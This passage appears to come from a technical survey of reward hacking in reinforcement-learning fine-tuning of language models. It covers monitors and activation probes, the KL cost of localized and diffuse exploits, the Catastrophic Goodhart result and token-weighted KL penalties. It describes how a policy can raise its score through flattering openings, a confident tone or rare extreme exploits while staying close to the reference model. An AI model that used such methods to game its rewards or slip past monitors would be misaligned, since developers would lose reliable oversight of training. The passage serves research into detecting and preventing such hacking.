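Accuracy alone didn't predict which monitor worked best. A penalty based on a probe of the model's activations eliminated hacking, although the probe was right 80% of the time during training. With the simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, hacking still averaged 15%. The simulated monitor's errors were random, whereas the probe may have detected early signs of hacking that the labels didn't count. With only three runs per setting, one bad run can also account for much of the difference.

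The researchers suspect that inaccurate penalties hurt coding performance because GRPO spreads them over parts of a program that aren't hacks, and they suggest using detectors that work token by token. This would help with random errors, which add noise at every token. It would help less if the monitor regularly misclassifies a particular legitimate technique as a hack, because the penalties on that technique don't cancel out.

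### The KL cost of localized and diffuse exploits

The KL penalty needs no monitor and applies to every token, so it might seem suited to both localized and diffuse exploits. Its total for a response is the sum of the costs at each position. If training moves a token from probability $q$ to $p$ and leaves the proportions among the other tokens unchanged, the cost at that position is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

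The unit is the *nat*, which simply means that the logarithms are natural ones. These are the costs of several changes:

| Change from the reference model | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| One token goes from 0.1% to 90% | 5.9 |
| One token goes from 10% to 90% | 1.8 |
| 100 tokens each go from 50% to 60% | 2.0 |
| 500 tokens each go from 50% to 60% | 10 |
| The chance of stopping after each sentence goes from 10% to 5% | 0.33 |

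The first row could represent a flattering opening that the reference model almost never writes. The third and fourth rows could represent a more confident tone, at about 0.02 nats per token. The last row is the earlier example in which answers double in length.

A limit of 8 nats would allow the opening but rule out the confident tone in a 500-token answer. A limit of 3 nats would rule out the opening but allow the tone in a 100-token answer. Both limits would allow the doubled length, though lengthening a real answer usually adds more KL than this because real answers don't stop at random. The KL depends on how unlikely the new text was and how many positions changed. A total KL limit therefore can't distinguish a localized exploit from a diffuse one, or either from an improvement. A useful proof step that the reference model would take once in a thousand attempts also adds 5.9 nats.

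The divergence at each position is more informative than the total. In the table, the rare opening has one position at 5.9 nats, while the confident tone has none above about 0.02. A cap on the divergence at each position would prevent the rare opening but not the confident tone or the extra length. It would also block useful changes, since reinforcement learning on mathematics made its largest changes at a small share of positions.

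Implementations also differ in which log ratios count toward each token's penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the gradients of a sequence-level and a token-level KL penalty. In the sequence version, each token's update depends on its own log ratio and those of all later tokens. In the token version, it depends only on the token's own. The later tokens' terms are the same kind of cross-term that reward targeting removes. Suppose an opening token has a log ratio of 0.5 nats and leads to 20 more tokens with log ratios of 0.1 each. The sequence version penalizes the opening by 2.5 nats, and the token version by 0.5. The token version therefore does less to discourage openings that lead to heavily altered text.

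### High reward at almost no KL

The total is also averaged over responses, so it can hide an exploit that appears in very few of them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can make the KL penalty useless. They write the score as true quality plus an error and consider how often the reference model's responses have extremely large errors. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a threshold $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

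To raise the average score by about $c$ points, a policy can write responses with errors above $t$ in a fraction $c/t$ of cases and otherwise behave like the reference model. The table shows the cost for $c = 5$ when the reference model exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ (a heavy tail) or $e^{-t}$ (a light one):

| Error threshold $t$ | Share of responses that exceed it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
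|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.0001 | 5.0 |

If reward errors are heavy-tailed, the policy gains at least 5 points with almost no KL divergence from the reference model by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. Kwa and colleagues show that, for such errors, some policies have arbitrarily high scores and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but no more true quality than the reference model. If the errors are light-tailed, the gain must shrink to zero along with the KL divergence. If light-tailed errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually produces responses of arbitrarily high quality.

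The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and with Starling 7B-alpha, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model with Starling alone. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. If 1% of responses used the best sequence they found, the KL divergence would be 13.35 nats and the average score would rise by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so others could still have extreme scores.

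The theorem shows that these policies exist but not that training finds them, and it doesn't apply to rewards with a fixed maximum, such as a pass-or-fail check. The ordinary failures of RLHF probably have another cause, since reward models get over-optimized even though their scores look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues attribute this over-optimization to errors that depend on a response's quality. For example, a reward model may overrate responses that lack substance. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

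### KL penalties weighted by token

If the total says so little, developers could vary the penalty from token to token. Researchers have proposed doing this in opposite ways.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, loosen it where the reference model is undecided. They multiply the cost at each position by

$$\left(1 - \frac{H}{H_{\max}}\right)^k$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's prediction, $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value, and $k$ sets the strength. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight. Success depended on a few critical tokens where the model had to handle the extra digit instead of treating the number as shorter. The model was less certain there than elsewhere. With the weighted penalty, it learned the right choice at these tokens and kept it. With the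 standard penalty, the probability of the right choice often slid back, and accuracy was much lower.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, apply a similar idea to larger models. Their method, Archer, ranks the tokens in each response by entropy, then gives the high-entropy ones a weaker KL penalty and more room to change in each update. In their experiments, training collapsed when they removed the KL penalty, while an equal penalty on every token slowed learning and lowered final performance. They also argue against excluding tokens from training, because updates at one position affect the others, and performance fell when they did so. This conflicts with the earlier finding that training only on forking tokens helped larger models.

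Neither study measured reward hacking. By calculation, weakening the penalty at high-entropy positions favors diffuse exploits. If the weight there is one-tenth, the penalty for a confident tone in a 500-token answer falls from 10 nats to 1. The penalty for the rare opening stays close to 5.9 nats, because the reference model is almost certain not to write it. Archer might not keep the penalty on the opening that high throughout training, since it measures entropy in the current policy's responses. Once the policy writes the opening about half the time, the position would count as high-entropy and the penalty would weaken.

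Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, make the penalty stricter on important tokens. They prompt the model to judge which of two answers is better and weight each token by how much the model attends to it when giving its judgment. They argue that important tokens dominate the reward and are therefore the most open to hacking. *Se-DPO* (2026) instead gives a token more credit by lowering its KL penalty, so the policy can move further at that token.

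The two choices reflect different assumptions about the evaluator. If the evaluator is right about an important token, the policy should be free to change that token, but if the evaluator is wrong, the policy should stay close to the reference model there. A token's importance isn't enough to determine whether the evaluator is right. For example, "thoughtful" matters a great deal to an evaluator that rewards flattery, and "six" matters to one that checks the cooking time.

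Huang and colleagues improved results on three tests of answer quality, but they argue for the claim about hacking without testing it in an experiment. Their loss complicates the argument because it multiplies each token's log ratio by the token's weight, so important tokens get larger updates as well as a stricter penalty. It is an open question which effect is stronger for an exploit. The method may offer no special protection against flattering openings, because it resets the first token's weight to the average in any response of at least five tokens. It does this because models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is.

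*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applies token weights to overlong reasoning, a problem spread across many tokens. It labels tokens as essential or redundant and keeps the normal KL penalty on the essential ones. Once a response exceeds its length limit, the method removes the KL penalty from the redundant tokens and adds a separate penalty for writing them that grows with the overrun. For a limit of 1,000 tokens, this second penalty is a third of its maximum at 1,500 tokens and half at 2,000. Removing the KL penalty makes sense because the reference model may also produce filler, which the KL penalty would preserve.
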